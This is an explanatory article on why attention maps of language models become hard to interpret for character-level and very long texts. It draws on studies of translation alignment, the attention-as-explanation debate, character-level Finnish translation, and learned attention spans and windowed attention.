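# Why attention maps become hard to read for character-level and very long text

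## What an attention map shows and how fast it grows

An attention map is a table of numbers from inside a language model. Each number measures how much one position in the text draws on another, as a share of everything it draws on. Researchers have looked at these maps since 2014 for clues to why a model produced a given output. The numbers are easy to extract and look readable, since a bright cell between two words suggests that the model connected them. For a twenty-word sentence, the whole table fits in a small figure and a person can read every cell, but the table for a page of text split into single characters is too large to read this way.

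### Tokens, queries, keys and values

A model first cuts its text into tokens, the units it processes. Most current models use subword tokens, as *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) notes. Common words stay whole and rarer ones are split into pieces. A character-level model cuts the text into single letters, spaces and punctuation marks. A byte-level model works on bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. In the usual encoding, UTF-8, a plain English letter takes one byte, an "é" takes two and most Chinese characters take three. *ByT5* (2021), a variant of an existing token-based model, reads these bytes directly, so its vocabulary has 256 entries. Developers of byte-level models don't have to build a subword vocabulary, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) explains, but the same text becomes a much longer sequence.

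At each position, the model holds a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token there and, after the first layer, some of its surroundings. The model uses this vector to compute three more, called the query, key and value. To update one position, it multiplies that position's query by the key at each position, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get an attention score for each key. The softmax function then raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The position's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

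Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the operation for all positions at once. Their paper introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the whole text, one per row, and d is the length of a query or key. QKᵀ is a table with one score for every pair of positions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with d = 64 a typical score is around 8 in size. Two scores that differ by 8 would give weights in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that weights this uneven leave training with almost no signal to learn from. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces the ratio to 2.7 to 1.

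One such computation is called an attention head. The standard model in the 2017 paper ran eight heads in parallel in each attention layer, each with its own queries, keys and values, because a single head averages everything it gathers into one output. The model stacked six layers for the input text and six for the output text.

The attention map of one head on one text is the table softmax(QKᵀ / √d). It has a row for each query position and a column for each key position, and every row sums to 1. The map shows how much weight the head gave each position but not the values V that those weights multiply, and a weight of 0.6 on a value close to zero adds almost nothing to the head's output.

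### How people read a map

The habit of reading attention maps comes from machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) built a translator that computed a set of weights over the English source words for each French word it produced. The model predated the Transformer by three years and had only one such map per sentence pair. The paper shows four maps in greyscale, with French words as rows, English words as columns, and white for a weight of 1. Most of the bright cells lie along the diagonal because the two languages mostly keep the same word order. They leave the diagonal where the order differs, as when "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne" and the French words match the English ones in reverse order.

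The training data contained only pairs of sentences, with no word-by-word matches, so the model learned which words correspond as a by-product of learning to translate. Some of the spread-out weights also made sense. For "the man", translated as "l'homme", the row for "l'" drew on both English words, which was necessary because the French article depends on the noun that follows. The evidence that people understandably found persuasive was four sentences, one that the researchers picked and three that they drew at random from those of 10 to 20 words.

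In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) measured how closely attention maps match word alignments made by people. They took the brightest cell in each row as the model's prediction of the corresponding source word. On 508 English–German sentence pairs, the alignment error rate, which is 0 for perfect agreement, was between 0.34 and 0.39 depending on the model. The Berkeley aligner, a program built specifically for aligning words, scored 0.32. The attention models came close to this even though their alignments were a by-product of translation. Luong, Pham and Manning also found their maps less sharp than the French ones and guessed that this was because German is harder to translate into.

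Two years later, Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, found more mixed results when they compared two German-to-English systems with human alignments. The system that carried its earlier attention results forward to the next word had an error rate of 0.37, and the one that did not had 0.60, against 0.31 for the alignment program GIZA++. Attention for nouns stayed close to the human alignment, but for verbs the mismatch was nearly twice as large, with attention spread over several source words. The system still predicted verbs better than nouns on average. Ghader and Monz concluded that a verb needs context from elsewhere in the sentence, so a dim, scattered row need not be an error. Reading a bright cell as a translation was therefore only a rule of thumb even in machine translation, where the practice began, with sentences that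 averaged about 25 words.

With the Transformer, a map's rows and columns could both come from the same text, and readers began to look for grammar instead of translations. Vaswani and colleagues printed examples in which several heads linked "making" to the distant words "more difficult", and two heads linked "its" sharply to a few earlier words, apparently to resolve what "its" referred to. They suggested that many heads had learned distinct tasks of this kind. However, they selected these examples and did not report how many heads behaved so cleanly.

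Word alignments still appear in current language models, but a reader has to find the heads that show them. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes "source heads" that concentrate on the words being translated, and other heads that respond to cues such as a language name or a colon. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) uses Google's Gemma model to translate speech while the speaker is still talking. Its developers scored every head by how often its brightest source cell matched a word alignment, and kept the best eight for each language pair. Even then, in a check on 78 examples, an average of only 17% of the translated units' attention went to the source text and 81% went to other parts of the prompt, whereas attention in Bahdanau's model covered only the source text.

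### Counting the cells

A map of a text with n units has n² cells. A 500-word page of English has about 3,000 characters, counting spaces. One head's map of that page has 250,000 cells if the units are words and about 9 million if they are characters, 36 times as many. At one pixel per cell, the character map is about 3,000 pixels tall, too tall for a 4K screen, which has 2,160 rows of pixels.

That map comes from only one attention head. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers of 12 heads each, so a character-level model of the same shape would produce 144 maps of the page, with about 1.3 billion cells in total.

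| Text and unit | Units | Cells in one map | Cells in 144 maps | One map, backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-word sentence, by word | 20 | 400 | 57,600 | 210 |
| 20-word sentence, by character | 120 | 14,400 | 2.1 million | 7,260 |
| 500-word page, by word | 500 | 250,000 | 36 million | 125,250 |
| 500-word page, by character | 3,000 | 9 million | 1.3 billion | 4.5 million |

The last column applies to models that write text one token at a time. These models can't use later tokens, so they set the scores for those positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. The remaining weights form a triangle of n(n + 1)/2 cells, roughly half the square. This leaves about half as many cells to read but barely changes the growth, since the triangle still grows almost 36-fold from words to characters.

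If each unit of a text is split into r smaller ones, a text of n units becomes rn units long, and its attention map grows from n² cells to (rn)² = r²n². The value of r is about 6 for English words split into characters, and somewhat lower for subword tokens split into bytes, because many tokens are shorter than a word. In *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026), for example, the token models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and the byte models had 9,216 positions for the same stretch of text. Here r is 4.5, so the map grows from 4.2 million cells to 85 million, about 20 times as many. In translation, where one text supplies the rows and another the columns, the map grows by a factor of r² if both texts are split into characters, and by a factor of r if only one is.

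The 2017 design was meant for shorter texts. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that self-attention, in which a text attends to itself, needs less computation than the older recurrent layers when the text has fewer units than the model's vectors have entries. Their standard model had vectors of 512 entries, and the sentences in translation work were usually far shorter than that. A page of 3,000 characters is well past this limit. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the memory for standard attention also grows with the square of the length. At 100,000 tokens, a single map has ten billion cells.

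Each cell on a character map is also less informative. The link between "man" and "homme" is a single cell on a word map but a block of 3 × 5 = 15 cells on a character map, and the formula doesn't determine which of them should be bright. The model might put the weight on the first letter, the last letter, or the space after the word, or spread it over all of them. A bright cell between an "m" and an "n" therefore has no obvious meaning by itself. Since each row still sums to 1, the average weight in the page's map also drops from 1/500 to 1/3,000.

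### Whether attention explains a prediction at all

An older dispute about attention maps concerns texts of any length. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested recurrent networks that used one attention layer to classify texts or answer questions. They reasoned that if the weights reflect importance, ranking words by weight should give a similar order to ranking them by their effect on the output. They measured effect by how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, and by how far it moves when the word is removed. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, average agreement with the first measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their datasets.

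Jain and Wallace's other test replaced the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the model put its weight on "waste". They constructed different weights that favoured "was", and the prediction stayed the same. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. They found such substitute weights in every dataset, though much less easily for medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few strongly indicative words determine the prediction.

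Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the ranking results but criticized the substitution test. A trained model computes its attention weights with a component trained jointly with the rest of the model. In the substitution test, a researcher replaces them with weights chosen separately for each text, which no model would produce. An average film review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so unsurprisingly, many different sets of weights give the same output.

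So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete rival models to match the original's predictions with attention as different as possible. They found such rivals, though the rivals' weights were less extreme than the hand-made ones. They then used each set of weights in a simple classifier that processed every word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 (out of 1) with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words and 0.700 with the rival's. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. But on records of anemia patients, the rival's weights worked just as well as the original's. On two sets of news texts, the full model did almost equally well with its attention frozen at equal weights, so attention can explain little of its performance there.

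Much of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. It can mean a plausible account, which a person finds sensible, or a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention mainly as *an* explanation among several, and agreed that their results should give pause to anyone who wants the one faithful account. People who inspect a model to find out what it did usually want the faithful account, so for them the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A survey by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), *Is Attention Explanation?*, found that the answer varies with the task and that attention does better on questions of grammar. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

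Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested the same question in models that generate text. They raised the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax, which increased the attention on those tokens by 16–24%. Retrieval of earlier content did not change in GPT-2 or in a small LLaMA model, seemed to get worse in a larger LLaMA, and came out about even in a fourth model. The test is weakened because they confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, while the null results came from distances of 40 to 90. Still, the results point in the same direction as Jain and Wallace's.

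Text length has little effect on how well attention weights match tokens' effects on the output. In Jain and Wallace's data, the agreement was about 0.4 both for film-review sentences averaging 19 tokens and for anemia records averaging 2,188. It was lower, 0.23, for puzzles of 8 tokens. Even if the dispute over attention were settled in its favour, maps of long texts would still be hard to read, because one head's character-level map of a single page has nine million cells and each row represents only one character.

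## Translating Finnish one character at a time

A translator works on one sentence at a time, so even a character-level translator has fairly small attention maps. *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2020) studies a model that reads Finnish and writes English one character at a time. Translating a sentence of 80 Finnish characters into 100 English ones produces a map with 8,000 cells. That fits on a screen, but most of the cells mean little individually, so Tang and colleagues summarised the weights by character in two ways, which give different impressions.

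### One model with one map

The model has an encoder that reads the Finnish sentence and a decoder that writes the English one. Both are stacks of recurrent layers, which process text one position at a time and carry a running state forward. The encoder has seven layers, the first of which reads in both directions, and the decoder has eight. For each English character, the decoder computes one set of attention weights over the Finnish positions. The model has a single attention head, so each sentence has only one map to read.

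Tang and colleagues trained the character model on about 2.1 million sentence pairs, with an alphabet of 379 characters. They put a separator between adjacent words and between words and punctuation marks. The model scored 17.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A subword model of the same depth scored 16.9, and a character model with only four encoder layers scored 16.3.

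These are old translation systems, and they were unusual even at the time. Libovický, Schmid and Fraser (2021), in *Why don't people use character-level machine translation?*, reviewed 145 papers on systems entered in a yearly translation competition from 2018 to 2020. Only two of the papers used characters, and 97% of the systems were Transformers by 2020. Tang and colleagues kept to recurrent networks partly because a character-level Transformer needed too much memory to train. Percentages from their one head can't be applied to the hundreds of heads in a current model. The difference between summing and averaging is arithmetic, though, so it applies to any attention map. Tang and colleagues also found evidence that a symbol with no meaning of its own can hold information about the word before it, which still matters for reading maps of the byte-level models of 2026.

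### Why a letter has no translation

The Finnish word "talo" means "house". Changing its first letter gives "valo" ("light") or "palo" ("fire"). As with "man" and "homme", no letter in "talo" corresponds to a letter in "house", so there is no matching pair for a bright cell to mark. *Fully Character-Level Neural Machine Translation without Explicit Segmentation* (Lee, Cho and Hofmann, 2016) lists this arbitrary relationship between spelling and meaning among the main difficulties of translating from characters.

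Names are an exception, because their letters often do match. *Neural Machine Translation with Characters and Hierarchical Encoding* (Johansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2016) shows the attention map for an English sentence that its model translated into German. The attention moved through the name "Lisette Verhaig" letter by letter, but for common words it fell on the first or last character. A plausible explanation is that the encoder read in both directions, so the state at either end of a word could represent the whole word. However, one sentence is weak evidence of a general pattern.

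The attention formula also affects where the bright cell falls. In *Structured Attention Networks*, Kim, Denton and colleagues (2017) translated Japanese, which has no spaces, from single characters into English words. Ordinary softmax attention generally put most of its weight on one character. They also built a version that estimates whether each character should be selected, taking neighbouring characters into account. This version spread its weight over runs of adjacent characters, and BLEU rose from 12.6 to 14.6. When the input was split into words, BLEU rose only from 14.1 to 14.3, which they thought unlikely to be significant. The single bright character in the ordinary map was therefore a poor guide to how much of the Japanese text was useful for the next English word.

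Column labels can also be misleading. Tang and colleagues' model computes its attention weights after seven recurrent layers have processed the Finnish sentence, so the state in the column labelled "l" also contains information about the rest of "talo" and about other words. A bright cell in that column shows that the decoder drew on the state at that position, but not that it used the letter "l" itself.

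### Sum and average

For their first summary, Tang and colleagues translated a test set and added up the attention each kind of character received. The totals mostly matched how common each character is in Finnish. They concluded that the model treats most characters equally over a whole translation.

Their second summary was the average weight per occurrence. Among the 20 most frequent characters, the separator now stood out clearly above the others.

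The two are consistent, because the total for a character is its average multiplied by the number of times it occurs. Suppose that a Finnish sentence has 70 letters and 10 separators, and that its translation has 100 characters. Each row of the map sums to 1, so there are 100 units of attention to distribute. Let every letter collect 1 unit and every separator 3:

| Character | Occurrences | Total attention | Average per occurrence |
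|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| separator | 10 | 30 | 3 |

In the totals, "a" gets ten times as much attention as "d", although each "a" gets the same attention as each "d". The separator's total is also large, but a reader expects that for such a common symbol. Over a whole test set, the most common characters occur thousands of times as often as the rarest, and a threefold excess is easy to miss on a chart with that range. Averaging over occurrences removes the effect of frequency and leaves only the difference between separators and letters.

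A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that the model gives no characters special weight, while one who saw only the averages would conclude that it depends heavily on word boundaries. The average is better for judging whether the model treats one symbol differently from another, and the total is better for finding which symbols supply most of the attention overall. However, weights are smaller in longer sentences, so a character that occurs mostly in short sentences will have a higher average. This can hardly explain the separator's higher average, because separators occur in sentences of every length.

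Tang and colleagues also found that a separator was the source character with the highest weight in 31.4% of steps. The share was 29.6% when the model was generating ordinary English characters and 39.6% when it was generating separators. These figures are consistent if separators make up about 18% of the output, which is reasonable for English. Lee and colleagues found Finnish sentences to be about eight times longer in characters than in words, which suggests that roughly 12.5% of the source characters are separators. Separators therefore got the highest weight about two and a half times as often as would be expected from their frequency alone.

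All of these summaries discard position. They pool every separator in the test set, so they can't show whether the decoder attended to the separator after the right word. A map with its bright cells after the correct words would produce the same averages as one with those cells scattered at random.

### What the separators hold

A high weight on a separator could mean that the decoder gets information about a word there, or that it needs no information from the source at that step but must still put the weight somewhere. Other researchers had found the second pattern in BERT, a Transformer for analysing text, where some heads seem to use separators as a way of doing nothing (later called an attention sink). Tang and colleagues argued that this can't explain the weights in their model, because the decoder has only one attention head through which to get information from the source.

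That argument isn't conclusive, because the decoder also uses what it has already written. After "hous", it can add an "e" with little help from the Finnish sentence. *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?* (Edman, Sarti and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in ByT5, a byte-level model, after further training for translation. The study used gradients to measure how strongly the probability of each new byte responds to the source and to the translation so far. The source mattered most at the start of a word, then its influence fell quickly while that of the word's earlier letters grew. With more training data, the source gained influence when the German and English words looked alike and the model could copy letters. If the Finnish model behaves similarly, some of the 29.6% comes from the middle of words, where it makes little difference which cell is bright. Tang and colleagues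 did not report first letters separately, so we can't tell how much.

Better evidence comes from classifiers trained to recover facts about a word from the encoder's states. In one task, the classifier judged whether a possible English translation of an ambiguous Finnish word was correct in that sentence. It reached up to 79.8% accuracy from the separator's state alone, compared with 83.0% from the first letter's state and 83.9% from the states of all the letters, combined by an untrained recurrent network. The separator's state and the first letter's state therefore both hold a good deal of the word's meaning.

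Finnish expresses much of its grammar in word endings ("talossa" is "in the house" and "taloissa" is "in the houses"), and the separator comes right after them. Including the separator's state made the classifiers better at recognising grammatical features but worse at recognising word meaning. Classifiers given only the separator's state identified grammatical number with about 72% accuracy, against 95.5% with all the word's states combined. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, accuracy was 88%, against 94.8% with an average over all the states. Tang and colleagues concluded that the information is spread over the whole word. These classifiers show that the information is present, but the decoder may not use it.

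In a follow-up test, Tang and colleagues retrained the character model from scratch, letting it attend only to separators, so that it had one column per word. BLEU fell from 17.2 to 16.0. When they restricted the subword model to the last piece of each word, its score fell from 16.9 to 14.3. So the separators can hold most of what the character model needs for translation, but the letters add something. Tang and colleagues took the character model's smaller drop as a sign that word-level information is easier to extract from characters than from subwords. It might also matter that a separator has no content of its own, while the last piece of a word has to represent both itself and the word.

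Because the model was new, its score shows how much information the separators can hold when training forces them to, not how much they held in the original model. Measuring that would require blocking the original model's attention to letters without retraining it, and Tang and colleagues did not report such a test.

The loss of 1.2 points may also be specific to their design. *An Efficient Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Zhao and Zhang, 2016) describes a system that keeps only the state at the last letter of each word and passes these states through further recurrent layers before the attention. It scored 30.5 on English-to-French, against 28.5 for a word-level translator. Johansen and colleagues built a similar model that kept only the states at spaces, and it beat their full character model by an average of 1.28 points on the test sets. In both designs, information could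 pass between the word states before they reached the decoder. A map with one column per word is much easier to read, and using one doesn't have to make translations worse.

### Combining characters before the attention

Splitting text at spaces only works for languages that put spaces between words. Lee and colleagues wanted a model that didn't rely on word boundaries, so they combined neighbouring characters by convolution, which slides a small window along the text and computes new numbers from the characters inside it. Their windows were one to eight characters wide. The model then divided the result into segments of five positions and, for each of these numbers, kept the largest value in the segment. It computed attention over the segments.

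The system grouped characters into segments to speed up training. It trained in about two weeks, while an earlier character model with attention over every character had taken about three months. Shorter segments gave better translations but slowed training. On Finnish the system scored 13.1, slightly below the 14.0 of a version that read subwords, but it reached 15.7 when trained on four source languages at once.

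The segments make the map five times narrower, but their boundaries don't line up with word boundaries. A Finnish word with its space is about eight characters long, so it spans two or three segments. A segment can also reflect characters outside itself, because a window of eight characters reaches into the previous segment. Up to twelve characters can influence a single column. A bright cell therefore indicates a stretch of characters that may contain the end of one word and the start of another.

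Gao, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *Character-Level Translation with Self-attention*, added convolutions to a Transformer without shortening the text. Each encoder layer applies convolutions with windows of three, five and seven characters, merges the results with another window of three, and adds the output to the original vectors. After this is done once, each position contains information from up to nine characters. The attention map is as large as before, but each column represents something closer to a piece of a word.

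A third approach leaves the grouping to the attention itself. In *Area Attention* (2019), Li, Kaiser and colleagues let each head choose between single characters and runs of adjacent ones. A run's key is the average of its characters' keys, and its value is the sum of their values. From example maps, they reported that heads attended to the whole word that a character belongs to. However, every possible run needs its own column, so the map becomes larger. For a sentence of 80 characters, including 10 separators, the designs compare as follows:

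| What one column represents | System | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| One character | Tang and colleagues, standard model | 80 |
| One separator | Tang and colleagues, restricted model | 10 |
| A segment of five characters | Lee and colleagues | 16 |
| One character combined with its neighbours | Gao and colleagues | 80 |
| A run of one to three characters | Li and colleagues | 237 |

Of these groups, Gao and colleagues examined the resulting alignments most closely. They translated French, Spanish and Chinese into English, with the Chinese characters rewritten as Latin letters. French is easier than Finnish because many French words look like their English translations, such as "gouvernance" and "governance", so a link between two letters can make sense. In their example maps, the model with convolutions had sharper weights on matching characters and words than the standard Transformer.

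The difference grew when Gao and colleagues trained one model on both French and Chinese. The standard Transformer's map of a French sentence became noisy, with its weight concentrated on a few characters, and lost many of the links between words. The model with convolutions kept more of those links. To check this on more examples, they used 500 sentences per language to measure how strongly each multilingual model's maps correlated with those of a model trained on that language alone. Adding Chinese lowered the correlation for French and Spanish less in the model with convolutions than in the standard Transformer. This measures how stable the maps are, since they were compared with another model's attention and not with alignments made by people.

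When Gao and colleagues added Chinese to the French training data, word links vanished from the standard Transformer's example map, but its French translations did not get worse. It scored 32.9 on French, compared with 32.5 when they trained it on French alone. The few characters that attracted the attention weight may have held information about whole words, as the Finnish separators did, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

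## Measuring how far back each head looks over 8,000 characters

A character-level language model predicts each character of a running text from the ones before it, so its attention maps can be far larger than those of a sentence translator. For a text of 8,192 characters, one head's map contains about 34 million backward-looking weights, and a model with 96 heads has 3.2 billion. In 2019, researchers at Facebook built a model in which each head learns its own attention span, a limit on how far back it can attend. They did this mainly to save memory and computation, but it also gave them one number to summarize each head.

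### Predicting Wikipedia one character at a time

Researchers compared these models on two datasets from Wikipedia, text8 and enwik8. text8 has 100 million characters, all lowercase letters or spaces, with numbers spelled out ("20" becomes "two zero"). enwik8 has 100 million bytes of raw text, including markup and non-Latin scripts, with 205 different byte values. In each dataset, 90 million are for training and the rest for development and testing.

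The score is in bits per character, and lower is better. Each character's score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct character, and these scores are averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives 1 bit, and guessing evenly among text8's 27 characters gives 4.75 bits.

Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues (2018) trained a Transformer with 64 layers and two heads per layer in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*. Each head could attend to at most 512 characters. The model scored 1.13 bits per character on text8 and 1.06 on enwik8, beating the recurrent networks that had held the record. With only 32 characters of context, its text8 score was 1.34. Doubling the context four times, to 512 characters, lowered this by 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03 bits, and a context of 1,024 characters brought no further gain.

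Distant text can still strongly affect the prediction of individual characters. Al-Rfou and colleagues took a passage about Mary, Queen of Scots, and replaced "elizabeth" with the made-up name "zjakdmu bmijwxn" at two points 434 characters apart. At the second point, the model failed to predict the "z" but then predicted the rest of the first name correctly. It could not do this when only the second "elizabeth" was replaced. Such cases are too rare to have much effect on an average over millions of characters.

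### A span for each head

*Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers* (Sukhbaatar et al., 2019) begins with two heads of an ordinary character-level Transformer. Head A puts its weight on recent characters, while Head B spreads its weight evenly over all the available context. An even spread over 4,000 characters gives each one a weight of 0.00025. This thinning of weights as the input grows is called dispersion. If both heads have the same limit on how far back they can look, a long limit wastes computation on Head A, while a short one cuts off most of the context Head B uses.

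They therefore gave each head a mask, a multiplier between 0 and 1 that depends only on the distance x between the current character and an earlier one:

m(x) = min(max((R + z − x) / R, 0), 1)

The model learns z separately for each head, and R is fixed at 32. The mask is 1 up to distance z, then falls in a straight line to 0 over the next 32 characters and stays there. The head raises e to the power of each attention score, multiplies the result by the mask, and divides by the sum of these products, so the weights still sum to 1.

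Suppose that a head has z = 100 and that only four earlier characters matter, all with the same score:

| Distance | Mask | Weight without mask | Weight with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 108 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 116 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 140 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

A score 0.69 higher would offset the halved mask at distance 116, because e to the power of 0.69 is about 2. No score can offset the mask at distance 140. The slope makes z trainable. With a sharp cut-off, a tiny change in z would usually leave every weight unchanged, so there would be no signal for which way to move z during training.

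To keep the spans from growing to the limit, Sukhbaatar and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. It equals λ/M times the sum of all the z values, where M is the number of heads per layer. With their usual λ of 0.000002 and eight heads per layer, extending one head by 4,000 characters adds 0.001 to the loss. Every z starts at 0, so a span tends to grow only while growing lowers the prediction loss by more than it raises the penalty.

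The learned span z depends on the size of the penalty, λ. When the researchers raised the limit to 8,192 characters, z did not grow beyond about 4,000, so they cut λ to a quarter of its value. A learned span is therefore the distance beyond which the benefit of looking further no longer outweighed the penalty they had set. It would probably be longer with a smaller penalty.

### Short spans below, a few long ones above

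The smaller model had 12 layers with eight heads each. With spans limited to 4,096 characters, all the heads in the lowest five layers stayed at the shortest possible span, 32 characters, while a few heads in the higher layers had spans of several thousand. Spans generally increased in higher layers, but not steadily, and heads in the same layer could differ greatly.

The average span on text8 was 314 characters, under 4% of the 8,192-character limit. The larger, 24-layer model averaged 245. Few heads have spans close to these averages. For example, the average would be 314 if 86 heads had spans of 32 characters and ten had spans of about 2,740.

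| Model | Layers | Span on text8 | text8 score | enwik8 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed context | 12 | 512 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Fixed context | 64 | 512 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Transformer-XL | 24 | 3,800 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| Learned spans, small | 12 | 314 on average | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| Learned spans, large | 24 | 245 on average | 1.07 | 0.98 |

The first two rows are Al-Rfou and colleagues' models. Transformer-XL stores the vectors from earlier stretches of text, so all its heads can attend to thousands of characters. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used the same storage method, which explains part of their models' lead over the fixed-context models. The comparison with Transformer-XL is more informative, because the larger learned-span model did slightly better with an average span about one-fifteenth as long.

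The penalty might have kept the lower layers' spans short even if distant text was of some use to them. Rae and Razavi (2020), in *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?*, tested this without a penalty. They trained versions of a 24-layer Transformer-XL on enwik8 in which some layers could use thousands of earlier characters and the others only 128. The score was 0.985 with long memory in all 24 layers and almost as good, 0.992, with long memory in four evenly spaced layers. Placement mattered more than number, since twelve long-memory layers at the bottom did worse than a single one at the top. Rae and Razavi suggested that a model has to assemble characters into a name before it can usefully search for that name thousands of characters back.

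They ran each version only once, but the differences by placement were large and agreed with the learned spans. Their best version had four long-memory layers and a memory of 512 characters in the other twenty. It scored 0.974, so restricting most layers improved the predictions. Similar concentration occurs in much larger token-based models. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found that in two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters, only a small minority of heads were good at recalling distant tokens, and most of those heads were in the later layers.

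### Longformer's windows

In *Longformer*, Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020) followed the pattern of the learned spans but set the distances by hand. Each position attends only to a window of nearby positions, so the number of weights grows in proportion to the text's length rather than its square. For 32,256 characters, the length they used for testing, a window of 512 gives about 17 million weights per head instead of 520 million.

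To choose the arrangement, they trained a small model on text8 with three settings. Windows that grew from 32 characters in the lowest layer to 512 in the highest scored 1.21 on the development text. A constant window of 230, the average window size in the other two settings, scored 1.23, and windows that shrank from 512 to 32 scored 1.24. The differences are modest but in the same direction as Rae and Razavi's.

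Beltagy and colleagues then trained the model in five phases, doubling the windows at each new phase, because the model needed many updates to learn local patterns before it could benefit from longer windows. The windows ended at 512 in the lowest layer and 8,192 in the highest. In the upper layers, two of the eight heads also had gaps in their windows, which lets a head reach further with the same number of weights. The small model scored 1.10 on text8 and 1.00 on enwik8, slightly better than the small model with learned spans, which scored 1.11 and 1.02.

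Longformer's lowest layer had a window 16 times as long as the 32-character span that Sukhbaatar and colleagues' heads learned. Within each layer, all of Longformer's heads had the same window size, whereas the learned spans varied widely. Longformer's window sizes are design choices, so a reader can't use them to tell which heads depend on distant text.

Longformer has a second kind of attention for classifying documents and answering questions. A few positions chosen by its designers, such as the words of the question, attend to the whole text, and every other position can attend to them. On an attention map, these positions form full rows and columns across a diagonal band. Training affects only the brightness of the cells within this pattern, because the design fixes its outline.

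### What the span leaves out

A learned span is a convenient summary because it is the same for every text, so a reader doesn't have to choose example sentences or average over them. Every weight beyond the span is exactly zero, so for a head with a span of 32, a reader can discard more than 99% of the cells in an 8,192-character map without losing anything.

The weight could be anywhere within the span, however. If a head puts 99% of its weight on the previous character and 1% on a character 8,000 positions back, its span must be about 8,000, although it is almost entirely local. A common alternative is the average distance weighted by attention, which is 81 characters for this head. But a head that spreads its weight evenly over the last 161 characters has the same average, so unlike the span, the average does not show that the first head looks 8,000 characters back.

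Average distance can still help predict which heads matter. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in blanks in a text over several steps. In each layer, it removes either the quarter of heads with the longest average distance or the quarter with the shortest. Removing the long-distance heads lowered accuracy much more, and the gap widened as the distance between the evidence and the blank increased.

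Such rankings become less reliable when many heads are restricted at once. In *BOSCH*, Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) limited some heads of Qwen3 models to the last 1,024 tokens and ran needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model must find a sentence planted in a long text. They chose the heads with several existing methods, including two developed to rank BERT's heads from local to global. In the 14-billion-parameter model, restricting the quarter of heads ranked most local by these two methods lowered the score from 99.6 to 96.9 and 99.0, respectively. With three-quarters of heads restricted, the scores fell to 30.2 and 14.1, while heads chosen by a search that tested combinations gave a score of 83.6.

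When this search had to restrict three-quarters of the heads, it left unrestricted about 15% of those it restricted when the target was half. Ghaddar and colleagues concluded that a head's role changes when others are restricted, although some of the turnover may be noise in the search. Learned spans partly avoid this problem because the model learns them all together. However, they describe a model trained under a penalty, and an ordinary model has no learned spans to measure.

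One number per head also hides variation from character to character. In another version of their model, Sukhbaatar and colleagues let the span change with the current input. The average span rose at the beginnings of words and inside compound words, such as before the "l" in "overlook", where the next letter is hard to guess from the last few. This version scored the same on text8 as the one with fixed spans.

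Above the first layer, distant text can still influence a head with a short span, because the vectors within the span already contain information from further back, much as the Finnish encoder's states did.

The span also doesn't show what kind of text a head attends to. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an ordinary token-based model, over 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from novels. About 60% of the weight went to attention sinks. Of the remainder, just over half went to the current token or the 64 before it, 18% to content words further back, and 17% to function words further back, such as "the" or "of", which Oskin says carry nothing the head needs. Nearly half of this distant attention may therefore have little to do with the text's content.

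### Whether distant text changes the prediction

The direct way to test whether a model uses distant text is to alter that text and see if the predictions get worse. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), an early study of this kind, found that a recurrent language model used about 200 tokens of context and was less sensitive to word order in the more distant part. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021), Sun, Krishna and colleagues ran similar tests on the Routing Transformer, which can take in 8,192 tokens. They used old books and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

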